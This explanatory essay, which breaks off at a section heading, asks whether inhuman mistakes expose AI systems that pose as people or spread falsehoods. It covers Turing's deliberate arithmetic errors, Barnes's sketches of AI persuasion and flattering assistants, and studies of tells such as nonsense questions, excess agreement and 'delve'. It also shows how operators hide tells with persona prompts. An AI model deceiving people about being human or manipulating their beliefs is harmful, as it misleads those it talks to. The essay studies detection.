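# Whether people would notice the inhuman mistakes of convincing AI systems, and adapt

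## What is the argument that inhuman mistakes would expose an AI?

According to one hopeful argument about deception by artificial intelligence (AI), a system that poses as a person or pushes a false view will eventually make a mistake that no human would make, people will notice, and society will adjust. This argument predates machines that could hold a conversation.

Suppose that Anna, who grows roses, meets a retired harbour pilot on a gardening forum, and they write to each other most days for seven weeks. He remembers which of her roses had black spot, and he is funny about his neighbours. He has also told her several times, falsely, that her water company hides its test results, and she has come to believe it. One Tuesday he describes his brother's funeral, and that Thursday he says the same brother is driving him to the dentist. When Anna asks how that can be, he thanks her for the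 correction and continues writing about the dentist.

An *inhuman mistake* is an error or oddity that a person in the same situation would be very unlikely to produce. People mix up days and names, and liars lose track of their stories, but hardly anyone describes burying a brother and then treats the death as a writing error. The definition can't be much stronger than "very unlikely", because people have done almost everything at some point. A *tell* is any sign from which an observer can infer that a machine is speaking, and it need not be a mistake. If the pilot had answered every long letter within four seconds, that would also have been a tell.

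The pilot is a *language model*, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to continue it, and usually tune further to hold conversations. Given the letters so far, the program computes which bits of text are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the letter and repeats the process. The brother exists only in those letters, so only the text itself keeps the program from writing that he died on Tuesday and then that he was driving on Thursday.

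Anna is wrong about two things that are easily confused. She thinks a man is writing to her. This is *identity deception*, or being wrong about whether one is dealing with a person or a machine. She also thinks that her water company hides test results. This is *content deception*, or a false belief produced by a system's words. Either can happen without the other. Someone who knowingly asks a chatbot about tap water and believes its false answer is a victim only of content deception. If the pilot had written only about roses, and accurately, Anna would still have been wrong about who he was. The hopeful argument is supposed to cover both kinds of deception, but the brother's return from the dead is evidence about who is writing and has no direct bearing on the water company.

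### The five steps

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The system makes inhuman mistakes.
2. People notice them.
3. Those who notice conclude that a machine is speaking.
4. That conclusion ends the influence.
5. Knowledge of the mistakes spreads faster than developers remove them.

If any one of these is missing, society doesn't adjust, or at least not by this route. For example, Anna won't notice anything if the pilot never slips, or if he slips while she is skimming his letter on a bus.

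Even if Anna notices the mistakes, she may decide that he is grieving, or drinking, or has had a small stroke, or that a nephew sometimes writes from his account. These are ordinary explanations, and for most of history they would have been much more likely than a machine. She may also decide that he is a human fraudster with too many victims to keep apart. That wrong guess would protect her as well as the right one, because she would stop writing to him. But she would then warn the forum about fraudsters, and its members would learn nothing about machines.

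Knowing that the pilot is a machine may not end its influence on her either. She may like the letters and keep corresponding. Or she may stop but still buy bottled water, because she remembers the claim about the test results and no longer thinks about where she got it.

Anna escaped, but for society to adjust, other people have to learn what she learnt while it is still true of the systems they meet. Developers can read the forum too, and if they fix the fault before most people have heard of it, the lesson applies to a system that nobody runs any more. The lesson can even do harm, because someone who has learnt that machines forget who is dead will more readily believe that a correspondent who remembers is human.

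Each step depends on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. If each of the five steps had a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier ones held, the whole argument would have a probability of about 0.33. With 0.9 for each step, it would be 0.59. These numbers are invented, and only illustrate how quickly an argument can become doubtful even when each step is likely.

But the observer needs to catch the system in only one of many messages, which probably explains why the argument appeals to people. Say each message contains an inhuman mistake with probability *q*, and Anna notices and correctly interprets such a mistake with probability *d*. Over *n* messages, she catches the pilot at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *qd*)ⁿ. Suppose *q* is 1 in 100 and *n* is 300, about a year of near-daily letters. If Anna never misses a mistake, she catches him with probability 0.95. If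 she catches one mistake in ten, the probability falls to 0.26. So "sooner or later" depends heavily on how good she is at noticing. The formula also overstates her chances, because it treats the mistakes as independent. Once she has explained away a funeral, she will probably find the next oddity easier to explain.

### The arithmetic objection

The early form of the argument concerns arithmetic. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator types questions to a man and a woman in another room and must work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. This game led to what people now call the *Turing test*, in which a judge converses by text and must say who is human. Turing guessed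 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes, which still allows for most interrogators being right. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025), language models now enable machines to pass the test.

One objection Turing considers is that machines cannot make mistakes. He suggests that, in terms of the game, this means the interrogator could set a few arithmetic problems and unmask the machine by its "deadly accuracy". He replies that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes chosen to confuse the interrogator, instead of trying to get the sums right.

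He had already given an example, without drawing attention to it, in a specimen dialogue near the start of the paper. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds gets the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721. The hundreds digit is one too low, which is what happens when someone adding on paper forgets to carry from the tens column, a mistake any schoolteacher would recognise.

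This answers the objection as stated, because a system with too much skill can do worse on purpose. But Turing comes closer to the modern argument when he adds that a mechanical fault would probably show in an unsuitable choice of mistake. If the machine had answered 12, for example, no interrogator would have blamed a forgotten carry. Turing offers no remedy for this kind of inhuman mistake, and remarks that philosophers like to ignore such faults.

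Hiding a skill is much easier than hiding a weakness. A system that adds perfectly only needs an instruction to add badly, but a system that loses track of who has died would have to detect that it had lost track, and if it could do that, it probably wouldn't have made the mistake. So Turing's reply works well against the objection about deadly accuracy, but it doesn't carry over to Anna's pilot.

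Late in the paper, Turing suggests another source of human-looking error. He expected the successful machine to learn somewhat as a child does, and thought human fallibility would follow naturally because nothing learnt is certain to give the right result. Gonçalves, who stresses this passage, reads Turing as wanting fallibility to emerge from experience and ruling out machines built specifically to pass. That seems to conflict with Turing's example of a machine that deliberately gets sums wrong, and Turing only tells the reader to reconcile the two passages. Either way, learning makes a machine likely to err, but not necessarily in the ways people do.

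Turing also saw that noticing depends on who is looking. In a 1948 report, which Gonçalves quotes, he wrote that one man may consider an object intelligent where another does not, because the second has found out the rules of its behaviour. He wanted the interrogators in his game to be average people who were not experts on machines. In answering an objection from mathematical logic, he wrote that someone who knows how a given machine works can set it a question it must get wrong, but that this defeats only that machine, and others may be cleverer. Similarly, people can spread the word about a trick question that exposes this year's chatbot, but it may not expose later ones.

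### Cat and mouse

By 2021 the worry was about politics rather than a parlour game. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes asked whether AI systems that are good at changing minds could do serious damage before AI became dangerous in other ways. She drew heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman and imagined optimistic, central and pessimistic futures five and ten years ahead, which she presents as sketches.

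Barnes's optimistic sketch makes the hopeful argument in a passage about authoritarian states that run propaganda bots. Within five years, people have worked out what sort of questions distinguish the bots from real people. The sketch calls this a "cat-and-mouse game", because the state retrains the bots and also stops people from telling each other which questions work. Most statements of the argument omit the second countermeasure, but an opponent who cannot remove the mistakes may still be able to suppress knowledge of them. Barnes's citizens also question the bots rather than just waiting for a mistake, whereas Anna would have had to suspect the pilot before she thought of testing him.

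In the same future, the state launches an AI celebrity who praises the party, and people ridicule it. Everyone knows the celebrity is an AI, so nobody has to expose it. People's resistance to such crude propaganda is enough to make the message fail.

In her pessimistic sketch, also set five years ahead, bots are very hard to tell from normal internet users, so a state can easily manipulate what looks like the majority view online. People's main defence is to assume that anyone they haven't met isn't a real person, which they find hard to keep up. The two deceptions work together, because readers who count bots as people form a false belief about what most people think. No single bot has to be persuasive or even interesting, and exposing one would hardly change the count.

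The central sketch is in some ways more troubling for the hopeful argument, because people in it know about the problem and still don't adjust. Ten years on, it is fairly obvious that AI assistants tell people what they want to hear wherever feedback is hard to get, but nobody makes a real effort to fix it.

Barnes gives another reason to doubt that exposing an AI is enough. She defines "highly competent persuasion" by an imaginary trial in which a person is told that they are about to talk to an AI that can fabricate realistic images and may be lying, and then talks to it for as long as they like. The system counts as highly competent if there is about an even chance that the person comes away trusting it above other sources for the next few days. Barnes gave a 15 per cent chance that such a system would arrive at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, assuming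 roughly $100 million of dedicated effort. She gave 30 per cent for a companion bot with the influence of a charismatic, opinionated partner. She called these "very made-up numbers", and they are of little use as forecasts. Her definition is more useful, because it shows that a system could in principle keep its influence over people who know from the start that it is an AI and may be lying.

### Why people might resist anyway

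Barnes doubts that persuasion in general will be easy for machines, mainly because ancestral humans probably faced strong selection both for manipulating others and for resisting manipulation, so there should be few easy tricks left. She finds some support in politics, where canvassing seems to have small effects and only about 5 per cent of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017.

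She concludes only that *short* interactions with parties people do not *trust* should not easily move them to make important changes in what they do. This conclusion does not extend to a friend or a spouse, and she thinks the scarcity of personal attention is the main limit on persuasion today. Anna's pilot has given her seven weeks of personal attention.

She counters that very weak systems already fool people. ELIZA, a chatbot of the 1960s, and Replika, a companion app, both gave some users the illusion of a person or a sentient being. This does not contradict the evolutionary argument, because a person can be stubborn about changing their vote and still readily believe there is someone behind a line of text. The evolutionary argument is a reason to think people have some protection against content deception, but the weak chatbots suggest that they have rather less against identity deception.

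The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has developed the evolutionary case furthest. He first set it out with Sperber, Clément and colleagues in *Epistemic Vigilance*. Humans depend heavily on communication, which exposes them to misinformation. For communication to stay worthwhile, they argued, people must have mental mechanisms for *epistemic vigilance*, or checking what others tell them. Mercier (2017), in *How Gullible Are We?*, reviewed the experimental evidence and concluded that these mechanisms work well. People compare a message with what they already believe, and they set their trust by how competent and well-meaning the source appears. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, interviewed him about his later book, *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), and summarised his view as being that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. He accepts that people believe wild rumours and buy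 quack medicine, but attributes such cases to flaws in mechanisms that mostly work.

In *Book Review*, on the site Traditions of Conflict, a reviewer of the book agreed that others have greatly exaggerated how gullible the average person is, but was far less persuaded that vigilance makes deception rare and unsuccessful.

Suppose Mercier is right. The mechanisms he describes would help Anna assess the pilot's messages and his apparent competence and goodwill, but they don't check whether he is human. It would be surprising if evolution had produced such a check, since our ancestors never corresponded with machines. The pilot seems kind and knows a lot about black spot, so this vigilance may well raise her trust in him. But it could also weaken his influence without her ever suspecting a machine. After the business with the brother, she might think him muddled and discount what he tells her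 about water.

People's checks on content also have a gap. Mercier writes in a later paper, *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), that vigilance leads people to reject messages that clash with their prior beliefs. If Anna already disliked her water company, she would have shown little resistance to the pilot's claim.

### Whether society adapts

The last support for the hopeful argument is Schubert's (2016) general claim, in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, that people who predict disasters tend to underestimate how hard others will work to avert them. His examples are Marx on revolution, predictions that resources would run out, and the millennium computer bug. One cause is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. Another is that forecasters slide between predicting a disaster and warning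 of what will happen if nobody acts.

Readers gave him the counterexamples of the First World War, the Titanic and the 2008 financial crisis. He replied that people do sleepwalk into disasters, but less often than they expect. As one commenter more or less pointed out, nobody in the exchange had a representative sample of past predictions, so the bias remains a plausible conjecture.

A blog essay, *Always Account for Adaptation*, applies the same thought to AI. Its author had stocked up on beans in Helsinki in early 2020, sure that Western societies would not respond to Covid-19, but most of them did, many quite aggressively. The essay predicts that once AI can produce a convincing picture of anything, or a convincing argument for anything, people will stop trusting pictures and arguments alone. If a convincing argument for a claim is equally likely to turn up whether the claim is true or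 false, hearing one should not change a person's confidence in the claim.

This kind of adaptation does not depend on inhuman mistakes, because people become warier of everything from unknown sources without having to catch a particular machine. It is therefore an alternative argument for the hopeful conclusion, but the adaptation has its own drawbacks. The essay concedes that anonymous phone footage might lose its value as evidence. On Anna's forum, the drawback would be *false alarms*, in which people mistake a real person for a machine, and real retired pilots would get fewer letters.

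*Always Account for Adaptation* accepts that adaptation could fail if AI capabilities are secret, concentrated in few hands and sudden, but argues that such a situation would limit itself, because anyone who used the capability aggressively would probably draw attention to it. One reader was unconvinced, having seen Reddit posts that kept their many upvotes even though the top comments called them out as AI. This is only an anecdote, but it describes people who noticed the AI and did not change what they did.

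Schubert lists conditions that make sleepwalking more likely, including that the disaster arrives too fast, that the people who would have to act cannot easily observe it, and that it is not salient enough to override more immediate concerns. The second condition matters most here. Programmers worried about the millennium bug could find the two-digit years in the code, but successful identity deception leaves no comparable evidence, because the people it fools do not know they have anything to report. The cases that come to light are those where the machine slipped and somebody noticed, so a public that judges by them will tend to think it catches most deceptions.

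## Which mistakes give an AI away, and how long do they last?

Anna's pilot gave himself away by talking about his dead brother as if he were alive, but a system can also give itself away by agreeing too often or by printing its own instructions. How long a mistake like this lasts depends mostly on its cause. Faults that come from having too little data of some kind tend to disappear when developers find more. Developers can also train out a habit that training instilled, and whoever runs the system can often suppress it sooner with a line of instructions.

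### Mistakes in odd places

Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that AI mistakes stand out more for their weirdness than for their number or severity. People mostly make mistakes at the edge of what they know. Someone who fails one calculus problem will probably fail the next, will do worse when tired, and will often admit to not knowing. A language model's mistakes are spread more evenly across subjects, so it might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. It also states its mistakes as confidently as anything else.

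This claim is too strong if taken literally, since models do better on easy questions than on hard ones, and the essay offers examples rather than measurements. If it is roughly right, though, an observer should look for mistakes about things the supposed person could not fail to know. Most conversations don't cover enough topics to reveal them. If the pilot tells Anna to prune in the wrong month, she could take it for an ordinary gardener's mistake. She would have little evidence that he is an AI until he did something like mix up port and starboard.

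Schneier and Sanders add that people occasionally make random, incomprehensible mistakes, which often point to a more serious problem. So it was reasonable of Anna to think of a small stroke. They also consider some odd AI behavior more human than it looks. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's answer, but it can also change the result of an opinion poll. Some models recall the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle, and people may do the same.

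One remedy they suggest is to train models to make more human-like mistakes, by penalising unintelligible ones more heavily. They want this for safety, because checks such as double-entry bookkeeping evolved to catch human error. But the training would also remove mistakes that give an AI away, so a developer might make AIs harder to recognise without meaning to deceive anyone.

### Nonsense questions

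For about two and a half years, one of the best-known ways to expose a language model was to ask it something absurd. In July 2020 the software engineer Kevin Lacker tested GPT-3, which OpenAI had just begun offering to testers, and described the results in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. GPT-3 handled common-sense questions so well that ten years earlier he would have assumed a human was answering. So he asked questions too silly for anyone to have written about. GPT-3 answered that his foot had two eyes, that the sun had one, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker advised judges in Turing tests to include some nonsense questions.

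GPT-3 gave these answers because it continues a text with what is likely to come next. Lacker had started each session with a standard prompt, a passage of sensible questions with confident factual answers. In a document like that, the most likely text after a question is another confident answer, whether or not the question makes sense. One commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* pointed out that once the text contains a silly answer, more silly answers become the most likely continuation.

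The Hofstadter in that title is the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who put similar questions to GPT-3 in *The Economist* in June 2022. He asked, for instance, about transporting the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt, and concluded that the system was hollow beneath a flashy surface. In reply, a reader who posts as "rictic" warned GPT-3 that some questions might be nonsense and told it to answer those with "yo be real". GPT-3 then often picked out the absurd questions. *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions* (2022) also records this warning.

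The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. In one commenter's trial, GPT-3 also replied "yo be real" when asked who Warren Harding's great-grandparents were, which fits this suspicion. GPT-3 did much better when another commenter reran the questions with a more thorough search through possible answers, so some of the failures probably came from the settings.

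A third commenter explained why the warning matters. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so a good text predictor should start with a low probability that a question is nonsense, say 1 in 10,000. To raise that probability to 80 per cent, it needs evidence that is about 40,000 times more likely if the question is nonsense than if it makes sense. After the warning, the starting probability might be 1 in 3, and evidence that is 8 times more likely is enough. A crude cue, such as the word "transport" next to "Egypt", could provide that. The starting figures are guesses, but they show that a model can pass the test with a warning and fail it without one.

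ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and a commenter soon reported that it got all of Hofstadter's questions right without the warning. There were only a handful of these questions, and they had been public for months. In March of that year, *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) had accused OpenAI of using about 40 contractors to correct GPT-3's wrong answers by hand. The evidence was thin, since the OpenAI description it quotes mentions only contractors labelling data for further training. But somebody who tries a famous trick question and gets a sensible reply can't tell whether the developers have fixed the underlying weakness or only that example of it.

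This tell therefore lasted from 2020 until late 2022 in systems with default settings. Operators could remove it almost from the start, though, because Lacker's own post linked to a prompt that dealt with nonsense questions. A person talking to a system can't see whether its operator has used such a prompt.

Some people test for an AI by asking odd but sensible questions. *A one-question Turing test for GPT-3* recounts how its author, wondering whether a "wrong number" text scammer was a bot, asked which food it would use to prop a book open. Answering requires some picture of books and food, and few people have written about the subject. Newer models have much less trouble with such questions.

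Language models still state falsehoods confidently in 2026. This matters for content deception, but it isn't a reliable way to identify a machine, because people do it too.

### Losing the thread and knowing too much

Lacker also asked GPT-3 what would be in a box of two shoes after he added a pencil and removed one shoe. It answered "A shoe" and left out the pencil. He compared this to a limited short-term memory. A language model can take in only a certain amount of text at once, its *context window*, and text outside the window doesn't affect the reply unless the operator feeds it back in.

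GPT-3's window held about 1,500 words. If Anna and the pilot each wrote 300 words a day for seven weeks, their correspondence would total about 29,000 words, so the brother's funeral would have dropped out of a GPT-3 pilot's window within a few days. By 2024 Google was offering a window of a million *tokens* (the words and pieces of words that models process), enough to hold the whole correspondence many times over. A model can still give too little weight to text inside its window, which is probably why a modern pilot would write about his dead brother as if he were alive. Schneier and Sanders note that training on more examples of finding facts in long texts reduces this fault as well.

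Contradictions are less inhuman than they seem. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) compared real conversations with ones that language models wrote for all the speakers, and found far fewer inconsistent and uncooperative moments in the models' versions. When the researchers told the models to include such moments as often as people do, the models included too many. So a lack of contradictions may be a sign of an AI, although few people would think to treat it as one.

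Excessive knowledge is the modern version of the deadly accuracy that Turing discussed. GPT-3 could list a video-game character's abilities and name the player Capablanca beat to become world chess champion, and Lacker warned judges not to count on trivia questions to expose it. Anna might find it remarkable that a retired pilot knew both things and spelled everything correctly. But this tell lasts only if the operator doesn't bother to remove it. A *persona prompt*, a set of instructions that gives a language model a particular human character to play, can specify what the character doesn't know and how carelessly he types.

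### Too much agreement

The most detailed study of conversational tells is *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?* (Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter, 2025). It had four language models write telephone calls between strangers, then compared these with 200 transcripts from Switchboard, a collection of real calls on set topics. The models were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and two smaller ones, Vicuna and Wayfarer. Varying the instructions for GPT-4 and Claude produced six sets of about 200 calls each.

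The simulated speakers talked too long. In the main part of a call, people said about 14 words before the other person spoke, GPT-4's speakers more than 50, and Claude's about 80. They also agreed too much. In one set of simulated calls, GPT-4 opened 24 per cent of turns with "absolutely", and used "I couldn't agree more" in another 7.5 per cent. Mayor and colleagues scored how close each turn was in meaning to the one before. In the real calls, this score fell from 0.57 to 0.55 as the conversation went on, but in that GPT-4 set it rose from 0.80 to 0.83.

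The models were especially bad at small words. People said "uh-huh" about once every hundred words, typically as a whole turn, to show that they were listening. The models hardly used it, and when they did, they often went on to make a long speech. After instructions to include words like "oh", Claude began 77 per cent of its turns with "oh" in one set of calls. "How are you" appeared in nearly all the simulated openings but in fewer than 30 per cent of real ones. Real speakers usually wound down a call with an "okay", which the models almost never did. Many of the simulated strangers also liked each other so much that they arranged to talk again or meet.

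Mayor and colleagues suggest several causes. The text that developers train models on contains little transcribed speech. Unlike a person, a model doesn't have to plan a sentence while speaking it, and it doesn't see or hear the listener losing patience. Developers' tuning has also made models tend to flatter and agree.

Flattery can't fully explain the copying, because models copy their partners even before tuning. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) measured how novel the words in a reply were compared with what the partner had said. On everyday dialogues, people scored 0.76, while untuned Llama 3 models scored between 0.67 and 0.68, so the models reused more of their partners' words. The smallest model copied somewhat less after tuning. Copying before tuning makes sense for a program that predicts text, because a word that has just occurred is more likely than usual to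 occur again.

Mayor and colleagues then asked people to judge the transcripts. Judges given excerpts of at least 400 words, and a one-pound bonus for a correct answer, took the models' calls for human 29 per cent of the time and real calls for human 64 per cent of the time. For snippets of four turns, the figures were 38 and 44 per cent, a gap that could easily be chance. Judges were worst at the openings of real calls, which they took for human only 29 per cent of the time. So the habits take a while to show and may not be noticeable in a short exchange.

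Vicuna and Wayfarer came closest to real calls in turn length and agreement, but judges found their long excerpts the easiest to recognise, calling only 18 and 16 per cent of them human. One set of Claude's calls had the longest turns, at about 84 words, and judges called 48 per cent of its excerpts human. Each set contributed only about five excerpts, so this pattern may be luck. If it isn't, readers don't go by the differences that linguists can count, even when those differences are real.

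The models in this study were already ageing when it came out. Bietti, quoted in Norwegian SciTech News' *Why ChatGPT is bad at imitating people* (2025), expected newer ones to narrow the gap but thought key differences would probably remain. Later work mostly supports him. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found that models used significantly fewer words of disagreement and negation than people in group conversations. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) had models play pairs such as a school principal and a teacher, and counted how many of eight style features the speakers matched in each other. Most models matched strongly in both directions, with less difference between high and low status than people show. OpenAI's GPT models matched only about four of the eight, so developers can evidently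 reduce this matching.

Another difference appears only when two parties work together for some time. According to *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of people or pairs of models that keep referring to the same thing settle on a shared shorthand, but mixed pairs don't. Anna might have noticed that after seven weeks she and the pilot still had no private name for the neighbour he complained about.

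In several of these studies, models wrote for every speaker, so two agreeable speakers could encourage each other. A model that writes to a stubborn person has less to agree with. Most of these models also weren't trying hard to pass as a particular human. The results show that the habit persists in 2026, but a determined operator might hide it.

### Pauses, faces and leaked text

In speech, an AI system also has to time its turns. Researchers at Tufts University tested whether a language model could find the points in a transcribed conversation where another speaker might come in. Tufts Now's *Researchers discover why AI does a poor job* (2024) reports that the model did far worse than people, and that the researchers blamed its training on written text, which contains very little unscripted talk.

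Slow replies were a more obvious tell, and a new design removed most of the delay. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, it said that its earlier voice mode had taken 2.8 seconds on average to reply with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. That mode used three separate programs to transcribe the speech, write an answer and read it aloud. GPT-4o processed the sound directly and replied in about a third of a second, roughly as fast as a person. Faster replies did not solve the Tufts problem, because a quick reply can still come at the wrong moment.

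The best-known facial tell lasted an even shorter time. In June 2018 Yuezun Li, Ming-Ching Chang and Siwei Lyu of the University at Albany published a method for detecting *deepfakes*, videos in which a program has replaced or generated a face. They had noticed that the people in these videos hardly blinked, because the programs had learnt from photographs and few people publish photographs of themselves with their eyes shut. Within weeks, Lyu had received links to fakes that blinked fairly normally. The fault was easy to fix once its cause was known, since anyone could add pictures of closed eyes to the training data. The video agents of 2026, which hold live conversations with a generated face, have different faults.

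Malformed hands lasted a little longer. The image generators that became popular in 2022 often drew hands with six or seven fingers, probably because hands in photographs are small, partly hidden and held in many different positions. Midjourney, one of the leading generators, released version 5 in March 2023, and users quickly noticed that it drew most hands correctly. Malformed hands still appeared after that and remained a reason for suspicion, but normal hands no longer showed that an image was real.

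Leaked text differs from other tells because it comes from careless operators. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, and operators sometimes publish a refusal without reading it. In January 2024 reporters found products on Amazon whose names were apologies for being unable to fulfil the request. Hardly any human seller would write such a name, and readers need no training to recognise it. But operators can prevent this by reading the text before they post it, so the tell exposes only those who don't, and better models won't change that much.

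### "Delve" and the dash

The words that language models favour reveal AI use only across many texts. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2024) examined millions of biomedical abstracts and found that "delves" appeared in those from 2024 more than 25 times as often as earlier trends predicted. They treated such excess words as a sign that authors had used language models, and in the published version of their study estimated that at least 13.5 per cent of the 2024 abstracts had been processed with one. A single "delves" proves little, since some people used the word long before ChatGPT.

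"Delve" became notorious as a sign of AI writing in early 2024. Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta (2025) found that it then became rarer in the abstracts of scientific preprints, while "significant", another word ChatGPT favours but one nobody had made fun of, kept becoming more common. Writers may have edited the famous words out or changed their instructions to the model, or newer models may have used those words less. Publicity seems to have shortened the time for which "delve" was a useful sign of AI writing.

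A tell can also stop working because people start to talk like the machines, even if the machines don't change. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024) studied recordings of academic talks on YouTube and found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, including "delve", became more frequent in *speech* after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that a model had written, but others had presumably picked the words up.

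How well a sign identifies machines depends on how much more often they show it than people do. Suppose one in ten of the strangers who write to Anna is a machine, and a certain word appears in 20 per cent of machines' letters and 1 per cent of people's. A letter with that word has a 69 per cent chance of being from a machine. If people adopt the word until it appears in 5 per cent of their letters, the chance falls to 31 per cent, so most of the writers Anna suspects because of that word are human. In this invented example, the chance falls even though the machines haven't improved.

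The em dash, a long dash that many writers use in place of a comma or a colon, became a popular sign of AI writing in 2025. It was an unreliable sign because careful writers had used it for centuries. Some of them stopped using it to avoid suspicion. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would now follow users' instructions not to use em dashes. After that, the absence of em dashes was very weak evidence that a person had written a text, although their presence might still suggest a machine had.

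### Can a machine without a body answer like a person?

All these tells came from quirks of particular systems. The cognitive scientist Robert French claimed to have found one that would last. He argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass a rigorous Turing test.

His argument rests on what he called *subcognitive* questions, which draw on unconscious associations. Examples are how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, from 0 to 10, and how good banana splits are as medicine. Most people find "Flugblogs" a terrible name, probably because it brings to mind "ugh", "blob" and "thug", and can imagine a banana split cheering up a patient. French argued that these associations come from a lifetime in a human body and a particular culture. Nobody could program them all in, because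 the possible questions are endless. Even a being exactly like us except for having eyes on its knees would have different associations, because it would experience riding a bicycle or wearing long trousers differently.

French's interrogator first asks a sample of people fifty or a hundred such questions and averages their ratings. She then asks both candidates the same questions and judges that the one whose ratings are closer to the average is the human. French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, added that such questions could even reveal physical differences between the candidates.

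The obvious objection is that people write about their lives, so the associations leave traces in text. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, tried to exploit these traces with a search engine. To rate "Flugly" as a name for a film star or a teddy bear, he counted how often words beginning with "Flu" appeared near "actress" or "bear", as a share of the relevant web pages that mentioned each. On a scale of 1 to 10, the name scored 1 for the film star, 2 for an accountant in a film and 10 for the teddy bear, the same order French had given. However, the film star's score rested on a single web page.

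French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, showed how shallow the method was. It rated lawyers slightly higher as kangaroos than as slimeballs, and 26 American undergraduates disagreed. It also rated "John" as the best of twenty names for both a father and a mother, because the words "father" and "mother" usually appear close together. French and Labiouse also argued that a well-informed interrogator could try her questions on the program in advance and keep only those it got wrong.

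Today's language models also learn largely from text, but they do far more than count neighbouring words, and they can now handle questions about mothers called John. French had softened his position by the time of *Dusting Off the Turing Test* (2012). The paper opens with an experiment in which readers press their palms together, fold down both middle fingers until the knuckles touch, and try to part each of the other pairs of fingers in turn. They find that the ring fingers won't separate. A computer without hands can't try this, but French conceded that somebody would describe the result online, where a program could find it. Publishing the question also made it less useful as a test. He even thought that records of enough human lives might let a machine build associations similar to a person's.

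French's original claim may survive in a weaker form. Mayor and colleagues cite a finding by Xu and colleagues that models' concepts still differ from people's where the senses and movement are involved. A patient interrogator with the right questions might be able to measure this difference. But French needed much more than a measurable difference, because his rule for picking out the human has a flaw that language models expose.

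The rule favours candidates close to the average, but individual people often differ from it. Suppose a typical person's rating is 2 points from the average because of their own history with banana splits, while a model that has learnt from millions of people is only 1 point away. French's interrogator would then pick the machine as the human. She would make this mistake whenever the model's error is smaller than the ordinary variation between people. This is plausible, because Mayor and colleagues mention a study in which a model gave nearly the same answer every time to questions of opinion. She could instead look for candidates who are suspiciously average, but a persona prompt with a few strong dislikes might then be enough to mislead her.

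French and Labiouse's second defence holds up better, since an interrogator who can test a model in advance will probably find a question it gets wrong. But as Turing noted, the question works only against that machine, so the interrogator has to know which machine she is facing, and Anna knew only that he was a harbour pilot.

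## Do people spot the machine when they are looking for one?

French's interrogator has a list of questions and a table of other people's answers. Ordinary people have neither, but they can look for a machine if somebody tells them that one may be present. *Warned detection* means spotting a machine after such a hint. It should be the easiest case for the hopeful argument, because a judge in a Turing test only has to look for signs of a machine, whereas Anna was reading about roses. Yet judges do badly in typed conversation against language models with a good persona prompt. They have done much better in speech, at least against the systems of 2024 and 2025.

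### What the percentages mean

Researchers run the test in two main forms. In the two-party form, the judge talks to one partner and says whether it is a person or a machine. In the three-party form, the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and must say which is the person. The machine's *win rate* is the share of three-party games in which the judge picks the machine as the human.

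A percentage from a two-party test is hard to interpret without knowing how often the judges took real people for human. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that in an earlier two-party study, judges took GPT-4 for a person 54 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 77 per cent. If the judges had taken real people for human 90 per cent of the time, GPT-4's 54 per cent would mean that they could often tell the difference, but if the figure for real people had also been 54 per cent, they couldn't tell at all.

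The three-party form avoids this problem because every judge, trusting or suspicious, has to pick exactly one of the two as the human. If judges guess, the machine wins 50 per cent of the time. A lower win rate means that judges usually find the person, and a higher one means that they usually pick the machine instead.

When the machine's win rate is well above 50 per cent, judges are doing worse than chance. Judges who are right only 27 per cent of the time would do better by reversing every verdict, so they must be responding to some real difference and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. They notice something, which is step two of the hopeful argument, but misread it at step three.

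A simple model shows why the form of the test matters. Suppose that witnesses vary in how human they seem, following a bell curve, and that people score *d* standard deviations higher than machines on average. A judge who sees one witness, and sets the cut-off halfway between the two averages, is right with probability Φ(*d*/2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. A judge who compares a person with a machine is right with probability Φ(*d*/√2). If *d* is 1, the probabilities are 69 and 76 per cent, so having a real person for comparison helps. But if the machine seems more human than people do, *d* is negative and the comparison makes the judge less accurate. A machine's win rate of 73 per cent in such comparisons corresponds to a *d* of about −0.87.

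### The five-minute games

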